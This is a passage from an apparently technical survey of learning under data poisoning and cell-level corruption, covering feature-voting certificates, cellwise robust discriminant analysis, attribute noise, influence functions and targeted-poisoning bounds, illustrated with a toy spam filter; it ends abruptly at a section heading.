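Each corrupted feature belongs to one group, so r corrupted features can change at most r votes. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner leads by g votes, the prediction is therefore safe as long as

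r ≤ ⌊g/2⌋,

where g is one lower if a tie would go to the runner-up. With 11 groups and a vote of 9 to 2, the lead is 7 and the prediction is safe for r up to 3. Three changed votes leave a result of 6 to 5, but a fourth would reverse it.

The bound holds even if the adversary changes those features in every training row and in the message being classified. A feature that the adversary changes in both places counts only once. The labels must be correct, however, because all the groups share them and a single flipped label could affect every vote.

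If the classifiers give the right answer on 70 per cent of clean mail with a lead of at least 2r votes, an adversary who controls r features can't push the error above 30 per cent.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two image datasets and two tables of numerical data. For the tables, a prediction counted as correct if it was within 3 °C of the true temperature (Weather) or 15 per cent of the true house price (Ames). The "safe" columns give the median number of corrupted features a prediction can withstand, counting wrong predictions as worse than zero, so at least half of the predictions are correct and stay correct when that many features are corrupted. They compared the method with randomised ablation, which hides random subsets of the features and protects only against changes at the time of use.

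| Dataset | Features | Safe, feature voting | Accuracy | Safe, randomised ablation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 784 pixels | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 93.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 75.2% |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 67.2% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd's conclusion that the extra protection comes "essentially for free" holds only in comparison with the other certified defence. The ordinary network in the experiments on unlearnable examples classified about 94 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Feature voting loses so much accuracy because each classifier uses so little of each input. With 115 groups on CIFAR-10, each network had about nine pixels.

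How the features are grouped matters too, because no classifier can combine features from different groups. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so it is better to give each classifier pixels from all over the image. Compared with random groups, regularly spaced ones raised the share of images with a guaranteed correct answer by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST.

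With more than two classes, a run-off election can improve the guarantee. Keivan Rezaei and others introduced it for voting over groups of examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted it to groups of features. In the second round, every classifier chooses between the two labels that got the most votes in the first. If 11 classifiers split 5–4–2 among three labels, the leader is only one vote ahead, so a simple vote can't guarantee the prediction against even one corrupted feature. But if the two classifiers that chose the third label both prefer the leader to the runner-up, the second round ends 7 to 4, and the prediction can withstand one corrupted feature. The run-off raised the median guarantee from 11 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10, and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

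The bound assumes that any corrupted feature can change its group's vote. For label flips, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains much tighter guarantees for voting by calculating how much corruption each classifier withstands. A similar calculation might improve the bound for features.

Feature voting gives no guarantee under a per-row limit, even for k = 1, because the adversary can corrupt a different column in each row until every group contains bad cells. Every vote may then change.

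### Few rows stay clean

Cellwise contamination can also affect every column and leave few rows clean. If each cell is corrupted independently with probability p, a row with d features is clean with probability (1 − p)^d. The table gives the share of rows with at least one bad cell.

| Bad cells | 5 features | 30 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 79% | 99% |
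| 10% | 41% | 96% | over 99.9% |

If 5 per cent of cells are bad, more than half the rows contain a bad cell once there are 14 features. Statistical methods that discard or downweight whole rows usually need a majority of clean rows, so they can fail at this point. Even when they don't fail, they waste data, because a row with one bad cell out of 30 still has 29 good ones.

### Repairing cells from the other features

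If features are related, the rest of a row may reveal what a corrupted value should be. Suppose a filter records the number of links in a message, the number of images, and the total of the two. If the row is "?, 4, 7", the missing link count must be 3. If it is "9, 4, 7", the total doesn't match, but any of the three numbers could be wrong. A fourth feature, say a score equal to the links plus twice the images, would help identify which one. In the row "9, 4, 7, 11", changing the link count to 3 is the only single change that makes everything consistent.

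Liu, Park and colleagues (2020), in *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption*, made this precise for data in which every feature is a weighted sum of a few underlying quantities. The redundancy q is the smallest number of features whose removal makes it impossible to work out all the underlying quantities. It is 2 for the links, images and total, and 3 once the score is included. A clean row can be recovered if fewer than q of its cells are missing, or if the adversary has replaced fewer than q/2 of them.

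Liu and colleagues studied how well the mean of Gaussian data can be estimated when an adversary sees the data and may corrupt any cells they choose, up to a share α of the total. Error is measured relative to the spread of the data. Without redundancy among the d features, the best possible error is of order αd, because the adversary can corrupt one cell in each of a share αd of the rows. With redundancy q, the adversary must corrupt about q cells in a row to make it unrecoverable, and the best possible error falls to order αd/q.

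Suppose there are 10,000 rows and 30 features, which depend on five underlying quantities. The redundancy is almost always 30 − 5 + 1 = 26. An adversary who may delete 3,000 cells, or 1 per cent of the total, could either damage 3,000 rows or put at most 115 beyond repair. A learner that ignored the relations between features would face 30 per cent damaged rows instead of about 1 per cent.

If the learner is given the relations between the features and the underlying quantities, it can easily restore missing cells by solving a system of linear equations. Otherwise, it can estimate these relations from the visible cells, provided that no column has lost too many. In the example with 30 features, the guarantee allows just under 4 per cent of each column to be missing. This method fails if an adversary can delete a whole column, because no cells remain from which to estimate how that column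 relates to the others.

Replaced cells are harder to handle because the learner must first find them. Liu and colleagues show that exact recovery is NP-hard in general. They give a faster randomised method, but it requires the relations between features to be known and has a weaker guarantee.

Experiments on five real datasets tested the repair of missing cells by deleting the smallest values in each column, which biases a simple average upwards. On three datasets, filling in the cells before averaging always gave a smaller error than taking the mean or median of the visible values. On the other two, it cut the error by up to half when few cells were missing, but the error became large when many were. Discarding incomplete rows was worse than ignoring the missing cells. These experiments concern averages, not classifiers, and they don't test cells whose values were replaced rather than deleted.

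### Discriminant analysis with bad cells

Some classifiers depend directly on such averages. Discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian distribution. It estimates the mean and the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, and assigns a new case to the class under which that case is most likely. A few extreme cells can distort both estimates.

Aerts and Wilms (2016), in *Cellwise robust regularized discriminant analysis*, replaced the mean of each feature with its median and estimated the covariance matrix one pair of features at a time. For each pair, they used Kendall's correlation, which compares every two rows to see whether the row with the higher value in one feature also has the higher value in the other. This correlation depends only on the order of the values, so a wildly wrong number does no more harm than a slightly wrong one that changes the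 order in the same way.

Working with two features at a time also avoids the shortage of clean rows. With 5 per cent bad cells, only 9.75 per cent of rows have a bad cell in at least one of two given features, whether the table has 30 columns or 3,000. The matrix may still be too noisy when there are many features and few rows, so Aerts and Wilms combined this approach with several forms of regularisation. The form that worked best overall favours similar matrices across classes.

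Aerts and Wilms simulated ten classes with 30 training rows each, replaced random cells with values around 10 or −10, and tested on clean data. The figures for the ordinary method with corrupted cells are approximate because they come from the average gains they report.

| Features | Bad cells | Ordinary method | Cellwise-robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 81.9% | 79.6% |
| 30 | 0 | 83.5% | 80.1% |
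| 5 | 5% | about 59% | 77.7% |
| 30 | 5% | about 46% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 10% | about 38% | 75.6% |

The robust method lowers accuracy on clean data by two to three points here. Aerts and Wilms describe the loss as small, but in another simulation with six classes and 50 features, the method lowered accuracy on clean data from 71.4 to 61.4 per cent.

A corrupted cell can look normal on its own. A child's weight, for example, may seem plausible until one compares it with the child's age and height. Centofanti, Dağıdır and colleagues (2026), in *Cellwise Robust Discriminant Analysis*, therefore use an estimator called cellMCD, which jointly chooses the centre, the covariance matrix and the cells to ignore. Each ignored cell incurs a penalty, so the estimator ignores only cells that fit badly with the rest of their row. By default it keeps at least 75 per cent of the cells in each column within each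 class, so it isn't designed for an adversary who overwrites a whole column.

Centofanti and colleagues also wanted to classify new cases that contain bad cells themselves. For each class, their method predicts each cell from the others and flags it if it falls outside a 99 per cent interval. Flagging enough cells can make almost any case fit almost any class, so the method lowers a class's score for each flagged cell. The reduction depends on how often that feature was bad in training and how far the value is from the class's centre.

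In simulations with three classes, 20 features and 10 per cent bad cells in the training data, both the new method and the one from 2016 stayed accurate on clean test data. When the test data had bad cells too, only the new method stayed accurate, so robust training alone isn't enough if the same faults occur when the classifier is used.

A test on real data gave a less clear result. The methods sorted 804 sweets sold in Switzerland into four categories, such as ice cream and biscuits, using nine nutritional values. The new method classified 83.2 per cent correctly, compared with 56.9 per cent for ordinary discriminant analysis. A method that guards only against bad rows reached 80.5 per cent, which was better than the 76.7 per cent for the cellwise method from 2016. With only nine features, most rows may well be clean enough for a row-based method to work.

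In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended cellMCD to estimate several classes jointly and proved that the joint estimator also has a high breakdown point.

### Random errors in yes/no features

Learning theorists have studied corrupted features mainly as random attribute noise, where yes/no features flip by chance and labels stay correct. How much this noise harms learning depends on whether all features flip at the same rate and whether the learner knows the rates. Random label flips, by contrast, only increase the amount of data a learner needs.

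*Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?* (Goldman and Sloan, 1992) showed that a learner can still learn monomials when every feature flips with the same probability below one half, even without knowing that probability. A monomial is a rule such as "spam if the message has an attachment, an unknown sender and no greeting". According to *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020), trying every monomial with up to k features and no negations, then choosing the one that best fits the noisy data, works only for flip rates up to ε/(2k), where ε is the target error. For ten features and a target error of 10 per cent, that limit is 0.5 per cent.

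Corruption rates that are unknown and differ between features are much worse. Goldman and Sloan call them "nearly as harmful as malicious noise", again because two different rules can produce the same data. Suppose that in clean mail, the features "has an attachment" and "unknown sender" disagree on a random 10 per cent of messages, and that one of them determines the label.

| | Case A | Case B |
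|---|---|---|
| True rule | Spam if it has an attachment | Spam if the sender is unknown |
| Flip rate, attachment column | 10% | 0 |
| Flip rate, sender column | 0 | 10% |
| Rows where the attachment column contradicts the label | 10% | 10% |
| Rows where the sender column contradicts the label | 10% | 10% |

In case A, the attachment column contradicts the label because of recording errors, and the sender column contradicts it because it is an imperfect substitute for the true feature. In case B, the causes are swapped. The contradictions in the two columns are independent in both cases, so the training data have the same distribution.

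The two rules disagree on 10 per cent of clean mail, so no learner can guarantee an error below 5 per cent. In general, no learner can guarantee an error below ν/2 at a flip rate of ν, so a learner that must get below ε can tolerate a rate of at most 2ε. For an error of 1 per cent, the limit is 2 per cent, compared with 0.99 per cent under malicious noise with a deterministic classifier.

If both features were flipped at the same rate, the learner could identify the true one. At a rate of 10 per cent, for example, the true feature would contradict the label in 10 per cent of rows and the substitute in 18 per cent. Knowing the unequal rates would also help, because the learner could then distinguish case A from case B. Scott Decatur and Rosario Gennaro found efficient algorithms for learning monomials and some related rules when the learner knows each feature's rate.

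The limit matters only if the classifier will be used on clean inputs. If the recording errors continue once it is in use, the learner only has to predict labels from noisy features, and its accuracy can be measured directly on the training data. Cheraghchi and colleagues point out that this is a much easier problem. The harder version arises when scientists want to know which feature determines the outcome.

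For some rules, even knowing the flip rates doesn't help. A parity rule marks a message as spam if an odd number of certain features are "yes", so a single flip reverses the answer. If the rule uses 50 features and each flips 10 per cent of the time, the noisy features give the right answer about 50.0007 per cent of the time. *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability* (Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, 2001) proved that no learner can learn parities on uniformly distributed inputs from a polynomial number of examples, unless some particular pattern of flips occurs fairly often.

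Much less is known about efficient learning when an adversary sets the features. In 1988, Robert Sloan claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for one such model, but he withdrew the claim in *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning* (Sloan, 1992) and left the question open.

When the data can't identify one rule, a learner can return a short list that contains a good one. In the example above, the list would have two rules, and checking a few messages by hand would show which is right. Cheraghchi and colleagues proved that a short list is enough for monomials that use few features and no negations, if the clean features are independent in small groups and every flip rate is below one half by a fixed margin. For parities, or rules that take a majority vote over half of the features, the list would have to grow exponentially with the number of features.

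## How far does contamination move one particular classifier?

Contamination can move a classifier far if a single training example can strongly influence the learned rule. For example, one planted example can reverse the rule if the learner averages its examples without limiting how large each one can be. If the learner limits each example's influence, a small fraction of bad examples shifts the rule only slightly, but even a slight shift can cause many errors when much of the clean data lies near the boundary.

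The limits of η and 2η describe the best that any learner could guarantee, but they don't show how contamination will affect a particular spam filter. Robust statistics has two older measures for that, the influence function and the breakdown point.

### How the mean and the median react

The influence function measures how an estimate responds to a tiny amount of contamination, and the breakdown point measures how much contamination the estimate can tolerate before it fails. *Robust Statistics for GNSS Positioning under Harsh Conditions* repeats Peter Huber's comparison with a bridge, where an engineer wants to know how a very small disturbance alters the structure and how large a disturbance would bring it down.

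If nine messages contain 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8 links, the mean and median number of links are both 4. If a spammer adds a tenth message with 1,000 links, the mean rises to 103.6 but the median only to 4.5. John Tukey's sensitivity curve multiplies each change by the sample size, here 10, which gives 996 for the mean and 5 for the median. If the tenth message had a million links, these values would be 999,996 and still 5.

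Frank Hampel's influence function is the version for unlimited data. Let T(D) be the estimate that a method gives for the distribution D, and let δ_z be the distribution that always produces the example z. Then

IF(z) = limit, as η → 0, of [T((1 − η)D + ηδ_z) − T(D)] / η.

A small fraction of outliers at a point z shifts the mean by that fraction times the distance from the mean to z, which has no upper limit. It shifts the median of a Gaussian distribution by at most about 1.25 standard deviations times that fraction, so 1 per cent of outliers moves the median by only about 0.013 standard deviations, however extreme they are.

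The breakdown points differ just as sharply, as the toy filter's link counts showed. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) gives the largest fraction of contaminated values that the median of m values can withstand as ⌊(m − 1)/2⌋/m, or 4,999 out of 10,000.

### How a bounded kernel limits the pull

A support vector machine chooses a function f, whose sign gives the label, by minimising the average loss plus a penalty λ‖f‖². If the loss is smooth, the best f satisfies

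f = −(1/2λ) · average of L′(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))·Φ(xᵢ),

where L′ is the slope of the loss and Φ(xᵢ) is the example after the kernel has transformed its features. Each example's pull is the product of these two factors. A kernel is bounded if the transformed examples can't exceed some fixed length. With a Gaussian kernel, they all have length 1. With a linear kernel, they are as long as the original examples, so a distant outlier pulls harder than an ordinary message.

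*On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gives conditions under which the influence function of classifiers trained by convex risk minimization exists and is bounded. It covers support vector machines, kernel logistic regression, least squares and the loss function of AdaBoost. The influence function is bounded mainly because the kernel is bounded, which limits both the transformed example and f(x). Since f(x) is limited and the label can only be +1 or −1, the slope of the loss is bounded too.

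The influence function formula requires a twice-differentiable loss, but the hinge loss has a corner. Van Messem (2011) extended the approach to losses with corners with the help of a more general derivative, and proved that many support vector machines for regression have bounded influence. He could verify one of the assumptions only for regression losses and left a closer study of classification to later work.

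For the hinge loss, we can instead bound the shift directly. *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines* (Hable and Christmann, 2009) quotes an inequality which implies that, with a Gaussian kernel and no separate offset, contamination at rate η changes the score f(x) by at most 2η/λ at every input x. If λ is 1 and η is 5 per cent, the limit is 0.1, so a message with a clean score of 0.3 is guaranteed to keep its label. If λ is 0.01, the limit is 10. No score can exceed 10 at that λ, so the bound cannot guarantee that any message keeps its label.

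Hable and Christmann proved that support vector machines with a bounded kernel remain stable under both small errors in many examples and large errors in a few, as long as λ stays fixed. They lose this stability if λ shrinks to zero as the sample grows, yet the proofs that they eventually reach the lowest possible error, whatever the distribution, all rely on shrinking λ. Even without this stability, the bound of Yan and colleagues still limits a consistent learner's added error to η/(1 − η) in the long run. This is possible because f can change a great deal without changing many labels.

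A limit on the total shift also gives little protection where data are scarce. Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, fitted curves to 101 points with inputs between −5 and 5, then added up to three identical points at an input of 100. These points greatly changed the fit with a linear kernel, while predictions with a Gaussian kernel stayed stable. But they warn that with a flexible kernel, a single added point can largely determine the prediction where there are few or no other data.

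### Why every classifier can pass the influence test

In *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments*, Nelson, Biggio and Laskov objected that every classifier passes the influence test on a bounded input space. If a feature always lies between 0 and 1, even the mean has bounded influence, because no planted value can be more than 1 away from it. In *Support Vector Machines for Additive Models*, Christmann and Hable (2010) note that linear and polynomial kernels are bounded exactly when the inputs are. Pixel values and word frequencies have fixed ranges, so the test doesn't distinguish a Gaussian kernel from a linear one on such data.

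The influence can still be infinite if a learner reacts in jumps. When two thresholds tie on clean mail, an arbitrarily small contamination can break the tie and move the boundary by a fixed distance. For learners that react smoothly, the size of the bound matters more than whether one exists. Researchers are still looking for conditions that guarantee a bound, as in *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation* (2024).

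### A separate error term for robustness

Nelson, Biggio and Laskov proposed to measure the damage as part of the classifier's expected error. Let h\* be the best possible classifier, h_C the best in the concept class, h_S the one the learner returns on the clean sample, and h_S′ the one it returns on the contaminated sample. The expected error above the unavoidable minimum is then the sum of three terms:

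- Approximation: R(h_C) − R(h\*), the cost of restricting the learner to the class.
- Estimation: R(h_S) − R(h_C), the cost of having a finite sample.
- Robustness: R(h_S′) − R(h_S), the cost of contamination.

The last two are averages over possible samples. If the four classifiers have errors of 2, 5, 7 and 12 per cent, the terms are 3, 2 and 5 percentage points. A richer class can reduce the approximation term and more data can reduce the estimation term, but neither necessarily reduces the robustness term.

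The robustness term is at most the probability that h_S and h_S′ predict different labels. Where they predict the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs don't contribute to the difference in error.

The probability that two classifiers disagree depends on the distribution of inputs, which the learner usually doesn't know. Nelson, Biggio and Laskov therefore used a uniform distribution as a reference and considered linear rules whose boundary passes through the origin. In two dimensions, two such rules with boundaries at an angle θ disagree in a pair of opposite wedges that take up 2θ of the full 2π, so the probability of disagreement is θ/π. The formula also holds in higher dimensions, because whether the rules disagree on an input depends only on its projection onto the plane containing the two weight vectors.

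The angle between the weight vectors has an advantage over the distance between them, because multiplying all the weights by ten moves the vector a long way but changes no label and leaves the angle at zero.

### Replacing 5 per cent of the examples

Consider a learner that sets its weights to the average of y·x over the training examples and marks a message as spam if w·x is positive. Suppose this average is (1, 0) on clean data and chance selects 5 per cent of the examples for replacement. In a large sample, the surviving examples still average (1, 0). If the planted ones contribute an average of c, the new weights are

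w′ = 0.95·(1, 0) + 0.05·c.

The adversary can contribute (−R, 0) by planting the input (−R, 0) with the label "spam". The first weight is then 0.95 − 0.05R, which is negative when R exceeds 19. The rule is then the exact opposite of the clean one, so it misclassifies every message if the clean rule was perfect. With a sample of 10,000 and no limit on R, a single planted example could reverse the rule.

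Suppose the learner shortens any contribution longer than R to length R, and that no clean contribution exceeds this limit. For R below 19, the planted examples can rotate the rule by at most arcsin(0.05R/0.95). They achieve this by pulling at right angles to the new weights. Relative to the original weights, that pull is mostly sideways at R = 3 and almost straight backwards as R approaches 19.

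| Cap R | Largest rotation | Disagreement under a uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0° | 1.7% |
| 3 | 9.1° | 5.0% |
| 10 | 31.8° | 17.6% |
| 18 | 71.3° | 39.6% |
| Above 19 | 180° | 100% |

Every row of this table has bounded influence, so all of them would pass the influence test. The influence function also gives only the slope at a contamination rate of zero. At R = 18, extending that slope to a rate of 5 per cent gives a rotation of 51.6°, but the actual maximum is 71.3°. The adversary can reverse the rule at a rate just above 5.26 per cent.

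If an adversary chooses which rows to replace, each replacement at R = 3 can remove a contribution of length 3 and add one of length 3 in the opposite direction, so the weights can shift by up to 0.3. The rotation is then at most 17.5° and the disagreement at most 9.7 per cent, almost twice as much as when the rows are picked at random. The adversary can reach this limit only if the clean sample contains enough long contributions in the right direction.

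In a large sample, random label flips multiply the average of y·x by 1 − 2η, which shortens the weight vector without rotating it. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves that this kind of classifier is immune to such noise.

### What the angle leaves out

The uniform reference doesn't depend on where the clean data lie. *Classification as Direction Recovery* (2022) shows that disagreement equals θ/π for any distribution that stays the same under every rotation. Independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and equal variances meet this condition, but clustered mail doesn't.

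The maximum rotation of 9.1° at R = 3 can have very different effects on two clean distributions with the same average contribution of (1, 0). If every clean message contributes exactly (1, 0), the rotation changes no labels. If instead 60 per cent of messages contribute (1.5, 0), 20 per cent contribute (0.25, 2.9) and 20 per cent contribute (0.25, −2.9), the clean rule still classifies every message correctly, but the rotated rule misclassifies all of one 20 per cent group. Its error rate is therefore 20 per cent, four times what the uniform reference suggests.

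Contamination can also rotate an imperfect clean rule towards a better one, so rotation need not raise the error. The probability that the clean and contaminated rules disagree is therefore only an upper limit on the increase in error, even when we calculate it for the true distribution.

The angle also doesn't measure changes in the threshold. In the toy filter, contamination moved the rule from "links ≥ 5" to "links ≥ 8" without rotating the classifier. We can treat the threshold as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, but then the inputs can't be uniformly distributed in all directions.

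### Later measures of stability

Some researchers adapted the breakdown point to classifiers. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* analyses a support vector machine that can ignore a chosen fraction μ of its training examples. Under a condition on the machine's settings, f stays bounded if the contamination rate doesn't exceed μ. But a bounded f can still have the wrong sign, so boundedness alone doesn't limit the classification error.

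For statistical tests, *Fragility measures for typical cases* counts a test as broken when replacing observations changes whether its result is significant. The angular breakdown point, which Zhao and others proposed in 2018, is also based on a failure of the decision. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) explains it as the smallest fraction of examples an adversary must replace to turn a linear rule by at least 90°. In the averaging example with R = 3, turning the rule that far takes 25 per cent of the examples if they are chosen at random, but an adversary who picks the rows could do it with as little as 16.7 per cent. The measure identifies when a rule loses nearly all its value, but like the angle, it doesn't depend on where the inputs lie.

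*Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* takes the data into account through a "margin for error", which indicates how far a rule can shift without losing performance. Dividing w′ by 0.95 changes no labels, so at R = 3 the attack has the same effect as adding a vector of length at most 0.158 to the clean weights. This changes a message's score, w·x, by at most 0.158 times the length of x, so the message keeps its label if its clean score is further from zero than that.

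In the clustered example, the messages that contribute (1.5, 0) have scores of size 1.5, which a change of 0.24 cannot reverse. The others have scores of size 0.25 that could change by 0.46, enough to reverse their sign. The margin therefore limits the error to 40 per cent. The actual attack reaches only 20 per cent, because turning the boundary towards one of the small groups turns it away from the other.

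## What can be guaranteed for a single prediction?

A learner can certify that its answer on a single input would stay the same even if an adversary changed up to a stated number of training examples. If the concept class contains the true rule, the learner can sometimes also certify that the answer is correct. The number of changes a certificate allows is often small. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the first certificates against arbitrary changes covered half of the test images when up to nine training images were added or removed.

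### Why a low average error does not protect a chosen message

In the earlier sample of twenty messages with 0 to 19 links, where the true rule is "links ≥ 10", suppose an adversary can flip two labels. Relabelling the messages with 12 and 13 links as legitimate can raise ERM's threshold to 14, and relabelling those with 6 and 7 links as spam can lower it to 6. Either attack can make the filter misclassify four of the twenty kinds of message, an error of 20 per cent, which is the 2η limit on average error. But an adversary who knows which message the filter will face can choose the attack that gets that message misclassified. Any of the eight kinds with 6 to 13 links, which make up 40 per cent of the mail, can therefore be misclassified.

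Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, defined the targeted error as the probability of drawing a clean example that L(S′) misclassifies for some sample S′ in A(S). The worst-case bound used so far is instead the largest clean error that any single S′ can cause.

The targeted adversary may use a different S′ for every test example. It has far more choice against halfspaces, which can tilt in many directions, than against thresholds, which can only move up or down. Gao and colleagues placed clean examples on two circles, one directly above the other, with spam on the upper circle and legitimate mail on the lower one. To attack a point on the upper circle, the adversary flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A slightly tilted plane then fits all the data, including the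 flipped labels, so ERM returns that plane and misclassifies the target.

With a budget of 1 per cent, each such attack raises the average error to only about 0.7 per cent, yet any point on either circle can be attacked successfully. Gao and colleagues proved that if an adversary controls a fixed fraction of the examples, however small, the targeted error approaches 100 per cent for any learner that would become accurate enough on clean data. In their experiments on real data, more accurate methods such as convolutional networks tended to be more vulnerable, and neither dropout nor a penalty on large weights helped.

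### How the achievable error grows with the VC dimension

A learner can resist targeted attacks by giving up some accuracy on clean data. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved that if the class contains a perfect rule, the best achievable targeted error is proportional to ηV, where V is the VC dimension. By contrast, the limits on average error don't depend on V.

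Their learner splits the data into about 7ηm groups, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are 100,000 examples, of which the adversary replaces 100, and V is 2. The learner then forms 700 groups of about 143 examples. The argument has three steps:

1. A good learner for clean data has an expected error of at most about V divided by the group size, here 1.4 per cent.
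2. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of the clean groups are wrong on a random message is at most six times that, or 8.4 per cent.
3. The adversary can reach only 100 of the 700 groups. On the other 91.6 per cent of messages, fewer than a sixth plus a seventh of the groups are wrong after the attack, so the majority is still right.

In general, the targeted error is at most 42ηV. Voting also protects against the attack on the two circles, because a group contains on average about 0.1 flipped examples, so about nine groups in ten contain none. But each classifier trains on only 1/(7η) examples, however many the learner has. Its clean error therefore need not shrink to zero, which is why this result doesn't contradict the one by Gao and colleagues.

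The error must grow with V. For example, suppose mail consists of one common kind and ten rare kinds that each make up 0.5 per cent, and the class contains every way of labelling them. A sample of 10,000 messages has about 50 copies of each rare kind. With η = 1 per cent, the adversary can relabel every copy of whichever rare kind the filter will face. A learner that follows the labels is then wrong, and one that ignores them can only guess, so at least half of the rare mail is misclassified, and rare mail is 5 per cent of the total. By contrast, an untargeted adversary could completely relabel only two of the ten kinds. The general lower bound is ηV/32, capped at 1 per cent. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how much of the wide gap between the constants 42 and 1/32 can be closed.

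The targeted error can shrink to zero if the number of examples the adversary can replace grows more slowly than the sample. For example, if the adversary can replace 100 of a million examples, the method of Gao and colleagues uses about 10,000 groups of 100 examples, so the adversary can affect at most 1 per cent of the groups.

### When no rule is perfect

If the best rule makes mistakes, a deterministic learner can do much worse than guessing. Suppose all messages look alike and half of them are spam. A sample of 10,000 will usually have within 100 of 5,000 spam labels. An adversary who knows the test message's label can therefore usually make the other label the majority by changing about 1 per cent of the sample. A learner that follows the majority is then wrong almost every time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner faces some distribution on which its targeted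 error is at least about twice that of the best rule.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, showed that a randomised learner can keep the excess error to order √(ηV), up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better. In the example, the learner could answer "spam" with a probability that rises steadily from 0 when 40 per cent of the labels are spam to 1 when 60 per cent are. At η = 1 per cent, the adversary can move the share of spam labels by one point, which moves this probability by up to five points. Hedging between the two answers adds at most another 2.5 points to the error rate. A steeper rise would give the adversary more influence, while a gentler one would make the learner hedge even when the answer is fairly clear.

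The guarantee can hold even if the adversary sees the learner's random choices. The learner can draw one number between 0 and 1 in advance and answer "spam" whenever the number is below the current probability. An adversary who knows the number can change the answer only if the number lies between the original probability and the altered one, which are at most five percentage points apart.

### Certifying that an answer is correct

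A stable prediction isn't necessarily correct. A filter that lets everything through gives perfectly stable predictions, since no training data can change them. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a correctness requirement. A robustly reliable prediction comes with a contamination level, and it must be correct if the class contains the true rule and the adversary changed no more of the data than that level allows.

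To compute the level, the learner finds the fewest training mistakes made by any rule that classifies the message as spam, and the fewest made by any rule that classifies it as legitimate. Suppose the twenty training messages arrive with correct labels and a new message has 15 links. The rule "links ≥ 10" classifies it as spam and makes no mistakes. A rule that classifies it as legitimate needs a threshold of at least 16, so it is wrong on the six training messages with 10 to 15 links. If the adversary changed at most five examples, the true rule makes at most five training mistakes, so it must classify the new message as spam. The answer is therefore certain up to a contamination rate of 25 per cent. For a message with 10 links, a single change could make the other answer possible, so the level is zero.

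ERM can carry out both searches. The learner adds copies of the new message, with the required label, to the training data. The copies outnumber the training examples, so ERM picks a rule that gives the message that label if one is available.

An attack can lower these levels. Balcan and colleagues proved that a message keeps its certificate at level η under every attack exactly when all rules that differ from the true one on at most 2η of the clean sample classify the message the same way. At η = 10 per cent, this covers the twelve kinds of message with fewer than 6 or more than 13 links. No learner whose certificates are always valid can cover more. A learner with enough data can certify over 80 per cent of inputs for halfspaces with nine features, when the inputs are spread uniformly over a ball and contamination is 1 per cent.

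### When every added example has the right label

Checking labels by hand doesn't rule out targeted attacks. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can add any number of correctly labelled examples. If the class contains the true rule, the attacker can't increase ERM's average error much, because ERM must still fit all the original examples. But the attacker may still be able to make it misclassify a chosen message.

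Suppose each rule marks messages as spam if their length lies in some interval, and no mail is actually spam. A learner that returns the longest interval containing no legitimate training message will pick the largest gap between training examples. An attacker can add legitimate messages to the other gaps until the target's gap is the largest, and so can make the learner mark any message outside the training data as spam. A learner that returns the shortest interval containing all the spam examples would return an empty interval here, whatever correctly labelled examples the attacker added.

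The cautious learner marks a message as spam only if every rule that fits the data does so. It works for every intersection-closed class, in which the overlap of two rules' spam regions is also the spam region of a rule in the class. For example, it works for boxes that set a range for each feature. More correct examples can extend the learner's spam region, but never beyond the true one. The required sample size is proportional to V/ε, plus a term for the failure probability, the same as without an attacker. Blum and colleagues showed that classes of VC dimension 1 and unions of a fixed number of intervals also remain learnable.

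Halfspaces have no such guarantee, even with only two features. The proof is easiest to picture in three dimensions, with inputs on a sphere. Suppose the true boundary cuts the sphere in a circle, and all the clean examples lie on that circle and have positive labels. The attacker adds equally many negative examples from a second circle of the same size that touches the first at the target. The two circles are mirror images, so the learner can't tell which one is original. The two possible true rules give the target opposite labels, so the learner is wrong half the time.

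This attack requires clean examples right at the boundary. If they all lie some distance from it, the learner can cover the space with small balls and give each input the label of a training example in the same ball. The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of features, and Blum and colleagues proved that the sample size must also grow exponentially in the worst case. A support vector machine can need a sample that large even if the attacker adds only one example. For the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, their bound implies that on some distribution the machine needs about 690 million examples to keep the share of attackable inputs down to 5 per cent.

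If the attacker can add at most t examples, voting works again. Blum and colleagues split the data into 10t + 1 groups and need about Vt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors.

### Certificates from voting

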